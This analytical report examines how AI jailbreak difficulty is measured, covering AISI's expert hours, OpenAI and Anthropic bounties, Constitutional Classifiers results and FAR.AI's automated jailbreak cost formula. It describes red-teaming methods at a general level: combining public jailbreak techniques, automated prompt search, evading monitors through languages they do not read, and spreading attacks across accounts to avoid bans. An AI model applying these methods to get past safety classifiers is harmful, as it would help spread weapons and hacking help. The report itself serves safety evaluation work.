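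Events later in the year support him somewhat better. Nobody entered the iPhone category at Pwn2Own in October. The criminals who adapted the leaked Coruna and DarkSword kits apparently still had no working exploit for iOS 26 in November, although they could learn from the code of earlier chains and had a strong financial motive.

The security firm iVerify thinks those leaks could end the scarcity. Exploit developers had kept certain techniques secret for years, which kept exploitation difficult even as finding flaws became cheaper. The techniques are now public, and iVerify says AI models can learn them and apply them to new targets. Calif's week-long attack on Apple's memory protection, with help from Mythos Preview, partly supports this, though it got past only one layer.

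If AI models made exploit chains cheaper to build, prices would probably be slow to fall, because they depend on what buyers bid as well as on the cost of building a chain. The number of chains on offer would rise first, as in 2020, when Zerodium turned sellers away but didn't change its top iPhone price.

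## Expert hours needed to jailbreak a model at the UK AI Security Institute

In AISI's Zero Energy test, the $168 cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attack didn't include jailbreaking the model. AISI measures that effort separately as time-to-jailbreak, in hours of expert work. In its best-known comparison, the time rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

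### How the test works

The testers belong to AISI's red team, which attacks AI models so that developers can fix the weaknesses it finds. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they ran a custom program that sent it thousands of prompts, and eventually it gave them a recipe.

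The team counts a jailbreak as universal if it works across a range of malicious requests to one model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, uses two standards of success when measuring how long a jailbreak takes. Its comparison of the 10-minute and seven-hour models measures the time until the model complies with a high share of harmful requests, and AISI warns that compliance doesn't show whether the answers were accurate. Its comparisons of providers and harm areas measure the time until the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI says its universal jailbreaks reliably reach that higher standard, so the difference may not matter much in practice.

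The trends report doesn't say when AISI starts counting the hours, whether they include building tools beforehand, or how AISI counts a search that a program runs unattended overnight.

Developers also help the team. For tests of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). The company also let the testers read the reasoning of its monitor models, which check conversations for dangerous content. It turned off the system that bans accounts, and the two teams met roughly once a week.

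Real attackers don't get this help, and the bans could matter a lot to them. Towards the end of the 2025 work, developing a universal jailbreak triggered many moderation flags. If, for example, a search triggered 200 flags and OpenAI banned an account after 10, an outsider would need 20 accounts. AISI's hours leave out the time and money needed to get them.

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so none of these searches stopped before succeeding. The time each search took is an upper bound on the work needed by experts with the same access, but an outsider may need much longer.

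### Ten minutes and seven hours

Both tests in the headline comparison concerned biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. An expert broke the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The later model took over seven hours, and the expert had to develop a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well. Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, which AISI rounds to 40.

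The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations". That is too much to conclude from two unnamed models, one harm area and one team. AISI doesn't say whether the same company made both models.

The two times also measure different kinds of work, since the ten-minute jailbreak reused somebody else's attack and the seven-hour one required finding a new attack. The comparison is still fair for an attacker who wanted help at the time, because the public attack was the quickest way to jailbreak the earlier model. Its developer had not blocked a known attack, as a software maker might leave a published flaw unfixed, and blocking such attacks is real progress.

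But the comparison can't show that new attacks became 40 times harder to find. If the public attack had taken three hours to find, finding a new one would have become only a little more than twice as hard. And if the new attack leaked, the later model might also be jailbroken in minutes until its developer blocked the attack.

### Providers, harm areas and downloadable models

In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the red team, said that some of the latest models from different companies took around 30 minutes to jailbreak and others around five hours. If the two models in the headline comparison came from different companies, a tenfold gap between them could have existed without any progress over the six months. AISI attributes such gaps mainly to how much each company has invested in its defences and which of its systems get the strongest protections.

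The difference between harm areas is larger. On a single model, the team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. This is the team's most informative published comparison because the model and testers were the same in both cases. The company had put far more protection around the narrow set of requests related to biological misuse. Some monitors, for example, look for only one kind of misuse. Requests with few legitimate uses may also be easier to block without annoying honest customers.

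This model's five-hour result applies only to biology, so a company that advertised it as the model's overall time-to-jailbreak would mislead people concerned about other kinds of misuse. Safeguard coverage can be uneven even within one area. AISI found that models answered some malicious requests directly, without a jailbreak.

Safeguards are weakest on models with downloadable weights. Anyone with a copy can cheaply remove the refusals that the developer trained into it and switch off any monitor, and the developer can't repair copies on other people's computers. Once someone shares a copy without refusals, others can use it without a jailbreak.

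A long time-to-jailbreak on a closed model gives only limited protection, because the best open-weight models are only months behind leading closed ones on cyber tasks. A patient attacker might get similar help by waiting for open-weight models to catch up. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models are still worthwhile because they give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available.

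### Capability and robustness

According to Davies, people once thought that smarter models might understand a situation well enough to stop giving harmful help. AISI checked this with data from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which contestants attacked AI agents and found 62,000 vulnerabilities. For each model, AISI compared the attack success rate with the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

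Models with higher GPQA scores were slightly more robust on average, but the relationship was weak. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.3).

This result measures the share of attacks that succeed across many kinds of request, so it can't show how capability affects the hours needed to get past a biology safeguard. It does count against the hope that safeguards will improve without special effort. AISI also describes how greater capability could weaken safeguards, since an attacker can evade a weaker monitor by writing to the model in a language or code that the model understands but the monitor doesn't.

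### Six hours in April 2026

In the system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI says that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests. The jailbreak worked on every such request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many turns. The New York Times reported a figure of "about six hours" for the newest ChatGPT in May, which is almost certainly the same result.

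The six-hour time can't be soundly compared with the earlier ones, because the models, the harm areas or both were different. The earlier times of 10 minutes and seven hours were for biology, while the six hours was for hacking. Plotting all three on one chart might suggest that safeguards had stopped improving by 2026. Comparing six hours with the 10 minutes that Davies gave for harm areas other than biology would instead suggest a 36-fold improvement.

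The six-hour figure predates several updates that OpenAI made to its safeguards in response to the attack. A configuration problem in the version OpenAI gave AISI prevented the testers from checking whether the final safeguards worked, so jailbreaking the model that customers received could have taken much longer than six hours or about the same time.

OpenAI had the same trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, and according to OpenAI they were "often developed within hours". The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected more testing to reveal similar ones. Blocking one attack doesn't necessarily make the next one slower to find.

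OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of better training, but the refusal rate can't be converted into expert hours. An expert who gets a refusal will try something else, unlike a tester who replays a fixed list of prompts.

Fixed lists of prompts also tend to favour new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed tests to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so those models were bound to score badly. OpenAI reduced this problem by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. It also tested the model against attackers that adapt to its answers over several turns, and counted the defence as successful only if it withstood all of a set number of attempts. This comes closer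 to measuring attacker cost, because each additional attempt uses more of the attacker's resources.

### Luck in a single search

The time an expert takes to find a jailbreak depends partly on luck, since they may try the right idea early or late. In a rough model where the chance of success is the same in every minute, search times follow an exponential distribution, in which very short and very long times are both common.

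Under this model, a single search gives a very imprecise estimate of the average search time. If that search takes seven hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 1.9 to 277 hours.

Under the model, luck alone would sometimes produce gaps like those AISI reports. If two systems are equally hard to jailbreak, the chance that either search takes at least *r* times as long as the other is 2/(1 + *r*).

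| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio | Chance of so large a gap by luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | 42 | 5% |
| Harm area, same model | 10 minutes | about 5 hours | 30 | 6% |
| Provider | 30 minutes | about 5 hours | 10 | 18% |

These chances assume that each time comes from one search, but AISI doesn't say whether it does. Real searches also differ from the statistical model because experts try known attacks first, and a search becomes less promising once those have failed. But the calculation still shows that a tenfold gap between two companies' models, based on one attempt at each, could easily be due to chance. The gap between harm areas is more believable than the 6% alone suggests, because AISI says it has often found jailbreaks much more easily outside biology.

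### How the hours do on the four tests

Time-to-jailbreak probably rises when only the defence improves. The comparison between harm areas suggests this, and the repeated rounds on GPT-5.6 Sol could have settled the question, because OpenAI strengthened the safeguards while the same organisation kept attacking the same model. A separate time for each round would have shown how much each set of changes slowed the experts, but OpenAI reports only "within hours" for all the rounds together.

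The number of expert hours needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the attackers' tools. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks. If its new tools had made the team twice as fast, six hours of work in 2026 would equal 12 hours in 2025, and GPT-5.5 would have been better defended than it appears from the raw times.

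Experience also shortens jailbreak times. The four private companies that tested GPT-5.6 Sol alongside AISI had worked with OpenAI over many launches, and OpenAI says that such testers don't start from scratch with each new model. The hours they spend on the latest model therefore exclude most of the time they spent learning how OpenAI's safeguards work. Better tools and growing experience thus both tend to hide improvements in the defence. New buyers bias exploit prices in the opposite direction, because they can push prices up even when the defence hasn't improved.

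Expert hours have an advantage over prices for comparing systems because they don't depend on who is bidding. But the comparison is fair only if the testers, harm area, date, criterion for success and help from the developer are the same. A company that shows testers its monitor's reasoning, for example, will probably have its model jailbroken in fewer hours than a company that shows them nothing, even if its safeguards are better. Publishing the hours without describing the testers' access would make the more open company look less secure.

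The measure predicts harm poorly. Seven hours is less than a working day and comes to about £600 in wages, even at £145,000 a year, which The New York Times says is the most AISI pays staff below senior level. The public is protected because few people have the necessary skill and those who try may lose their accounts. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts but gives no figure. A novice who can copy a published jailbreak doesn't need the skill, so the harm depends heavily on whether attacks leak and how quickly developers block them.

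Davies himself calls the time his team takes "a pretty rough metric" and says AISI is working on better ones.

### Calibrating the clock

Repeating each test with independent teams would reduce the effect of luck. If ten teams attacked the same model separately and averaged seven hours, the 95% confidence interval under the exponential model would narrow to between 4.1 and 14.6 hours. The spread between teams would also show whether seven hours was typical of experts or only of AISI's.

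Ten teams searching at once would find their first jailbreak sooner, after 42 minutes on average, but would still have put in seven hours of work combined. A developer needs the elapsed time to estimate how soon an attack will appear after launch, and the total hours to estimate what the attack costs. The same distinction applies to bounty programmes, which bring in many more searchers.

OpenAI already had most of what it needed for such a test in June 2026. AISI and the four private companies were all looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, and all could see the monitor's reasoning and the labels its classifiers gave to each message. But OpenAI kept changing the safeguards in response to their findings, so a team that started late faced a different system. To get comparable times, OpenAI would have had to freeze one version, stop the teams from sharing attacks and start timing every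 team at the same point. The common rating system for jailbreaks that OpenAI says it is developing with other companies could help by defining when a team has finished.

To separate better defences from better attackers, analysts need a reference model, an old model that its developer keeps running with its original safeguards. Suppose experts take four hours to find a new jailbreak for the reference model in 2025 and one hour in 2026. The attackers have become four times as fast. If a new model takes six hours in 2026, it would have taken about 24 hours with the skills and tools of 2025, so its safeguards are about six times as strong as the reference model's. Without the reference model, an analyst would see a rise from four hours to six and conclude that safeguards had improved by only 50%.

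This method holds the defence fixed and lets the attacker change, the reverse of running an old AI model against each new version of Firefox. It suits human testers better, because experts can't unlearn a year's experience.

The testers' memory is also the main difficulty with a reference model. A team that has already broken the model can reuse its old attack and finish in minutes, which would make attackers look far faster than they are. Each new measurement therefore needs experts who have never attacked that model, and a rule that only new jailbreaks count. Even with these precautions, published attacks will gradually make the measurements less reliable, so a developer would do better to set aside several old models, keep their safeguards private and retire each model after a few uses. The set would also need to include more than one kind of safeguard, because a new tool may defeat monitors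 quickly but do little against trained refusals. A single rate for converting 2026 hours to 2025 hours would then be wrong for both.

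## Rewards for universal jailbreaks

AI companies also pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, and these rewards are the closest AI equivalent of an exploit price. Each reward is for achieving a specified goal on a particular model, and someone either claims it or doesn't. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies in July 2025, it listed only Anthropic as paying for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI opened its first bounty for one the same month.

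### OpenAI doubles its reward

OpenAI's bounties for universal jailbreaks cover biological risks, and the first two also covered chemical risks. The terms below come from OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), and from the July 2026 notice in which it turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme.

| Announced | Target | Challenge | Top reward |
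|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | one prompt that gets answers to ten questions | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | the same, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, only in the Codex desktop app | one prompt, five questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | a "predefined biosafety challenge"; GPT-5.5 terms unchanged | $50,000 |

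In the first three rounds, OpenAI promised the full reward only to the first person to succeed. In the first two, it also offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several prompts.

The last column doesn't necessarily show that OpenAI's models had become twice as hard to jailbreak by July 2026. OpenAI doubled the reward for GPT-5.5 on the same day, and in its notice it neither mentioned a change to that model's safeguards nor explained the increase. It may have wanted more applicants, or to outbid Anthropic, whose top reward had reached $35,000 by January. Pesoli and colleagues observe that software makers adjust their rewards when they expect a different number or quality of reports. Google paid a record $17 million in bounties in 2025, over 40% more than the year before, and later revised its Android and Chrome rewards with AI in mind.

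The challenge's difficulty also changed while the reward stayed at $25,000. Adding the condition about moderation in the GPT-5 round made it harder, and halving the number of questions in the GPT-5.5 round probably made it easier. A prompt with an independent 80% chance of working on each question would clear ten questions 11% of the time and five questions 33% of the time.

The difficulty of a challenge also depends on which questions it uses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first large test, in which more than 30 reports contained a reasonably detailed answer to the easiest question and only four contained one to the hardest. Five hard questions could therefore be a tougher challenge than ten of mixed difficulty.

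### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that monitor conversations with Anthropic's Claude models and block those that move into forbidden subjects such as weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an early version.

Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 people who applied, and about 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so Anthropic usually says "over 3,000". The participants submitted 113 reports. Anthropic paid $95,000, almost all of it for partial successes.

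None of the reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One seemed to, but it relied on a programming error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Anthropic didn't count it because the classifier itself had worked. A real attacker wouldn't care which part had failed, so as a measure of attacker cost, the test arguably produced one success.

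This early version also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. A company can make jailbreaks more expensive by refusing more requests, so the cost of a jailbreak means little unless the company also reports its refusal rate.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a protected model online for a week and let anyone attack it. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got the model to answer all eight, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

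In Schechter's terms, the finders sold the universal jailbreak for the $20,000 prize. But his cost to break also includes failed attempts. If everyone's time was worth $50 an hour, the 3,700 hours that produced this one universal jailbreak cost $185,000. The prize was also a poor guide to effort because Anthropic announced it only on the third day, after people had already been attacking the model without being offered money.

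Nobody broke the 2024 system, but that doesn't show it was stronger. At the demonstration's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, there would still have been about a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. Anthropic later wrote that participants in its bounty had found one universal jailbreak, which seems to refer to the demonstration.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

In May 2025 Anthropic raised its top reward to $25,000 for a test of new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report results for four systems. The first system protected the same model, so its results probably include that test. They count a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets answers to at least six of eight questions in half the detail an unprotected model would give. In the table, a universal jailbreak is one that does this for all eight.

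| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Universal | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 33 hours on average |
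| A check on the model's internal activity, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 30 hours |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, a large practical improvement on a system that refused 44%.

The evidence that the last system is also harder to jailbreak is weaker, because there were so few high-risk jailbreaks. If the first and last systems were equally strong, the last would still have had one or none about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts. Chance alone would produce a gap that large from the first system only about 4% of the time, so the newer designs as a group are probably harder to jailbreak.

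Anthropic also changed the terms before testing the last two systems. It raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with marking guides, all of which could affect how many jailbreaks people found. It also cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Someone whose jailbreak worked on six questions then had less reason to report it, even though it would have counted as high-risk, and this alone could have lowered the count.

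A successful jailbreak can also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. So two jailbreaks could earn similar rewards even if one is much more useful to a criminal.

Anthropic's standing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past the classifiers on its most advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. But the public had had very little time to look, because Anthropic released the model on 9 June and suspended access for everyone three days later, after the US government imposed export controls.

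Those controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from finding. Anthropic classed this as a minor jailbreak because weaker models could find the same flaws. In a separate dispute that month, according to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined a researcher's examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only public information. Whether a model's reward remains unclaimed therefore depends partly on Anthropic's judgement of what counts, which the rules of the standing bounty leave to its "sole criteria and discretion".

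### The rule of three

A test with no successes can still put a limit on how easy a system is to break. Suppose that every hour of work has the same chance *p* of producing a universal jailbreak, whatever happened in the other hours. The chance of finding none in *n* hours is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To find the highest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

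e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no success in 3,000 hours, *p* is at most about one in 1,000. If *p* were higher, the chance of finding at least one jailbreak in that time would have been more than 95%. At $50 an hour, this limit on *p* would put the average cost of a universal jailbreak at $50,000 or more.

The same rule gives a rate of at most one success per 1,570 hours for the first test, which took an estimated 4,720 hours, and at most one per 580 hours for the 2026 system, which was attacked for 1,736 hours. The newer system has the weaker guarantee because people spent less time attacking it.

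Anthropic estimated the hours from usage logs. For the first test, it calibrated the estimates against participants' own reports, which Sharma and colleagues say may have made the total too high.

The larger problem is that the participants ranged in skill from professors and professional testers to motivated newcomers. If only 5% of the 3,000 hours came from people with any real chance of success, the test contains 150 useful hours, and the rule gives an upper limit of one success per 50 hours for those people. The test would then not rule out that hiring one of them would cost about $2,500 per success, on average, at the same hourly rate.

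Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that participants attacked the third system in the table 569,000 times without finding a universal jailbreak, but that experts outside the bounty found some with considerable effort and automated tools. Automated attacks have since done at modest cost what took people thousands of hours.

The hours are also not independent. The 183 active participants in the first test averaged about 26 hours each. If a jailbreak takes 100 hours of continuous work, as one in the table did, most participants would have stopped long before finding it. Many also start with the same published attacks, so the hundredth person to try one adds almost nothing.

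The February demonstration shows how far off the rule can be. If participants spread their effort evenly over the week, they had spent about 2,640 hours by the end of the fifth day, and none had cleared all eight questions. The rule would have put the rate at no more than one success per 880 hours. Four participants then succeeded in the remaining 1,060 hours, or one per 265. If the chance of success had been constant, the probability of all four successes falling in the last two days would have been less than 1%. Participants probably built on what they had learned earlier in the week, and the prize may have drawn in more effort.

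### Low rewards, restricted entry and secrecy

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these bounties are too narrow and pay too little. It also criticizes the companies for admitting mainly people with relevant experience, requiring non-disclosure agreements and not publishing which reports they have accepted or rejected. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company pays fairly. Another OpenAI safety bounty had rewarded only six reports. The essay says OpenAI might have been avoiding payouts, but that its systems were more likely already fairly robust.

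The complaint about money has some merit. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI will pay more than three times as much for an exceptional flaw in its ordinary software security as for a biological jailbreak. Anthropic's first bounty paid participants an average of about $20 an hour, and the demonstration paid about $15. Someone who needs 100 hours for a one-in-ten chance at $50,000 can expect to earn $50 an hour on average, well below what AISI's best-paid testers earn.

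Restricted entry, like low pay, weakens the lower bound that an unclaimed reward puts on attacker cost. Companies have reasons to screen applicants, since the questions concern weapons and open bounties attract many poor reports. But the open demonstration produced a universal jailbreak after 405 selected people had failed to find one. The systems and questions differed, so this is only weak evidence that Anthropic's selection missed capable attackers.

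Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks reflects its case for secrecy. It gives a jailbreak the highest score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. This makes sense because a published universal jailbreak can save every later attacker the work of finding it. Even after the company blocks it, a small variation may still work, whereas a software patch usually fixes a particular flaw permanently.

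That is a good reason to withhold the prompts, the model's answers and details of the classifiers, but not the number of participants, the hours they worked or how many succeeded. Anthropic published those figures for its early tests and named the demonstration's winners without revealing a working jailbreak. The current rules are stricter for participants, who may disclose only that the bounty exists and that they are taking part.

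OpenAI has disclosed less. Its confidentiality agreements cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications, and its July 2026 notice does not mention whether anyone had won an earlier round, so an outsider can't tell whether $25,000 was an upper bound on the cost or a weak lower bound. Secrecy could also discourage entrants when only the first success earns the full reward, because they don't know whether that reward is still available unless OpenAI tells them privately.

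### Making a bounty work as a price

For a bounty to work as a price, the company would have to keep one version of the model and its safeguards unchanged while the reward was open. It could then publish:

- how long each reward was on offer, and when anyone claimed it
- how many people took part, with their hours grouped by experience and including those who gave up
- how many questions a jailbreak had to answer, and in how much detail
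- every payment, including those for partial successes
- how many reports the company rejected, and why
- what automated tools participants used, and what those cost to run

It should also report failures as lower bounds, as *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does when it estimates the cost of automated searches for universal jailbreaks. When none of the jailbreaks it tested was universal, it gives the cost as at least $14,200 with 95% confidence, under its assumptions about the attacker, rather than treating the model as unbreakable.

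In July 2026, OpenAI ran something close to Ozment's auction, in which a buyer finds the minimum price by raising the reward until somebody sells. For 18 days it offered $50,000 for jailbreaking GPT-5.5, on the same terms that had previously carried a reward of $25,000. If nobody had claimed the $25,000 and somebody then claimed the $50,000, the minimum price for a jailbreak from that group of researchers probably lay between the two. If somebody had already won the $25,000 in the spring, the increase doesn't help measure the minimum price. OpenAI could publish which of these happened, with the dates, without revealing any prompts.

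## Dollar and computing costs of automated jailbreak search

The result of a bounty depends on who takes part. An automated search avoids that problem because the same software can run the same attacks on every model and record what each attempt cost. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, published the results of such a search in July 2026. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the dollar cost a particular kind of attacker should expect to find one universal jailbreak.

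### How FAR.AI searched

FAR.AI's researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. More than 100 million combinations are possible. The researchers tried 1,000 that the software drew at random and 500 that an experienced tester chose by hand.

FAR.AI also prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they eliminated combinations in rounds. They first tried each combination on eight requests in an area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on another 24, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. They counted it as a universal jailbreak for that area if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

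An AI model scored the answers. The researchers checked 600 of its verdicts by hand and found that it counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

### The formula

The dollar estimate assumes an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and works through the combinations in random order until one proves reliable:

cost = *c* × [*K*₁ + *s*(*K* − *K*₁)] × (*V*/*W*) × *R*

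The first factor, *c*, is the average price of one attempt. It depends on how much text the model reads and writes and on what its developer charges.

The term in square brackets is the average number of attempts per combination. The attacker screens each combination on *K*₁ = 8 requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. A share *s* passes, and the attacker tests each of those combinations on 95 more requests, for a total of *K* = 103. It takes 103 tests to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% chance of accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of accepting the stronger one.

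The attacker tries *V*/*W* combinations per success, where *V* is the number of combinations in the pool and *W* is the sum of their probabilities of passing both the screen and the longer test. A combination that works on 95% of requests adds almost 1 to *W*. One that works on exactly 75% adds only about a third, because FAR.AI counts borderline cases for less.

*R* raises the cost when the successful combinations share techniques. FAR.AI measures the overlap between two combinations by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either. For two equally reliable jailbreaks, *R* is 1 plus the overlap, so an overlap of one half gives an *R* of 1.5.

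Suppose an attempt costs $0.05, 5% of combinations pass the screen, the attacker goes through 50 combinations per success, and *R* is 1.5. The expected cost is then:

$0.05 × [8 + 0.05 × 95] × 50 × 1.5 = $0.05 × 12.75 × 75 ≈ $48

An attacker who skipped the screen and ran all 103 tests on every combination would pay about $386, so the attacker's skill in this model is mostly in dropping unpromising combinations early.

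The case for *R* is doubtful. Someone who draws at random from a pool of 1,000 candidates has the same chance of hitting one of ten successes whether or not the ten are alike, which undercuts FAR.AI's reasoning that ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten unrelated ideas. *R* is a better guide to what happens after the developer blocks one of the ten, since a fix for one version may stop the other nine.

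### Results for four models

FAR.AI applied the formula to the random search and got these estimates:

| Area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
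| Hacking | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting any that worked in at least one area. The tester's hand-picked list was half as long but produced 385 and 231. The success rate rose twelvefold for Grok, from 6.3% to 77%, and twenty-six-fold for Gemini, from 1.8% to 46%. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

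The dollar estimates leave out what such a tester would charge. That might not matter much for a single jailbreak, because at Grok's 77% success rate an expert would need to write only one or two combinations.

FAR.AI also publishes a simpler average, its total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, which comes to $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For Grok, hacking is the cheapest area by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of the four breakable areas by the formula. FAR.AI doesn't explain the reversal. Many of the hacking jailbreaks may have been borderline or near-copies of one another, which only the formula discounts.

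The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates what $58 buys by describing an attack that extracts harmful information from Grok in every area tested. The search found no universal jailbreak for biology, and most of the randomly drawn jailbreaks worked in only one area.

The comparison between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 is the most useful for judging progress, because FAR.AI tested both within about two weeks using the same method. The hand-picked list produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more. The developer had apparently strengthened only the biology defenses, and an overall score would have hidden that improvement.

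### Why twelve results are the same

Twelve of the 20 estimates are "over $14,200". In those cases no combination succeeded, so *W* is close to zero and the formula would give an almost infinite cost. FAR.AI instead sets *W* to about 3, following the rule of three, and reports the result as a 95% confidence lower bound.

The bound therefore depends on how many combinations FAR.AI tried. If it had tried 10,000 random combinations without success, the bound for the same models and safeguards would have been "over $142,000". The figure can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either has stronger biology safeguards than Grok.

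The $14,200 bound also looks too high for an attacker who screens first. Under the rule of three, a search that finds nothing gives a lower bound of about a third of its cost, so this bound would require a search costing about $42,600. FAR.AI found 63 jailbreaks on Grok at an average of $58 each, so the whole random search of that model cost about $3,650. The biology part can't have cost more than that, so it supports a bound of at most about $1,200.

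FAR.AI most likely calculated the bound for an attacker who runs all 103 tests on every combination. It reports the same $14,200 for that attacker, and the figure barely changes when the screen uses one request instead of eight. An attacker who drops each failing combination after eight attempts would spend about a thirteenth as much, or $1,100. If prices per attempt were similar across models, the proven gap between Grok and the two strongest models would be about twentyfold. FAR.AI advertises a gap of over a hundredfold, which could still be true because the bound is only a minimum.

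Scoring errors may have contributed to the empty biology row. The scoring model missed a third of the real successes in biology, more than in any other area. If it missed them at random, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would have scored 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't have been entirely random, since FAR.AI found ten biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. But an empty cell in the biology row is weaker evidence of good safeguards than an empty cell for hacking, where the scoring model missed only 11% of real successes.

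### What else moves the dollar figure

The formula multiplies its other terms by the price of an attempt, so a company that doubled its prices would double its score without changing its safeguards. A price cut, or a change that shortened the model's answers, would look like a loss of security.

Gemini's simple average cost per jailbreak is 4.8 times Grok's. A factor of 3.5 reflects a real difference in how well the safeguards held, because the same 1,000 combinations yielded 3.5 times as many jailbreaks on Grok as on Gemini. The remaining factor of 1.4 arises because FAR.AI spent more on searching Gemini. Publishing the number of attempts per jailbreak beside the dollar figure would let readers separate the two effects.

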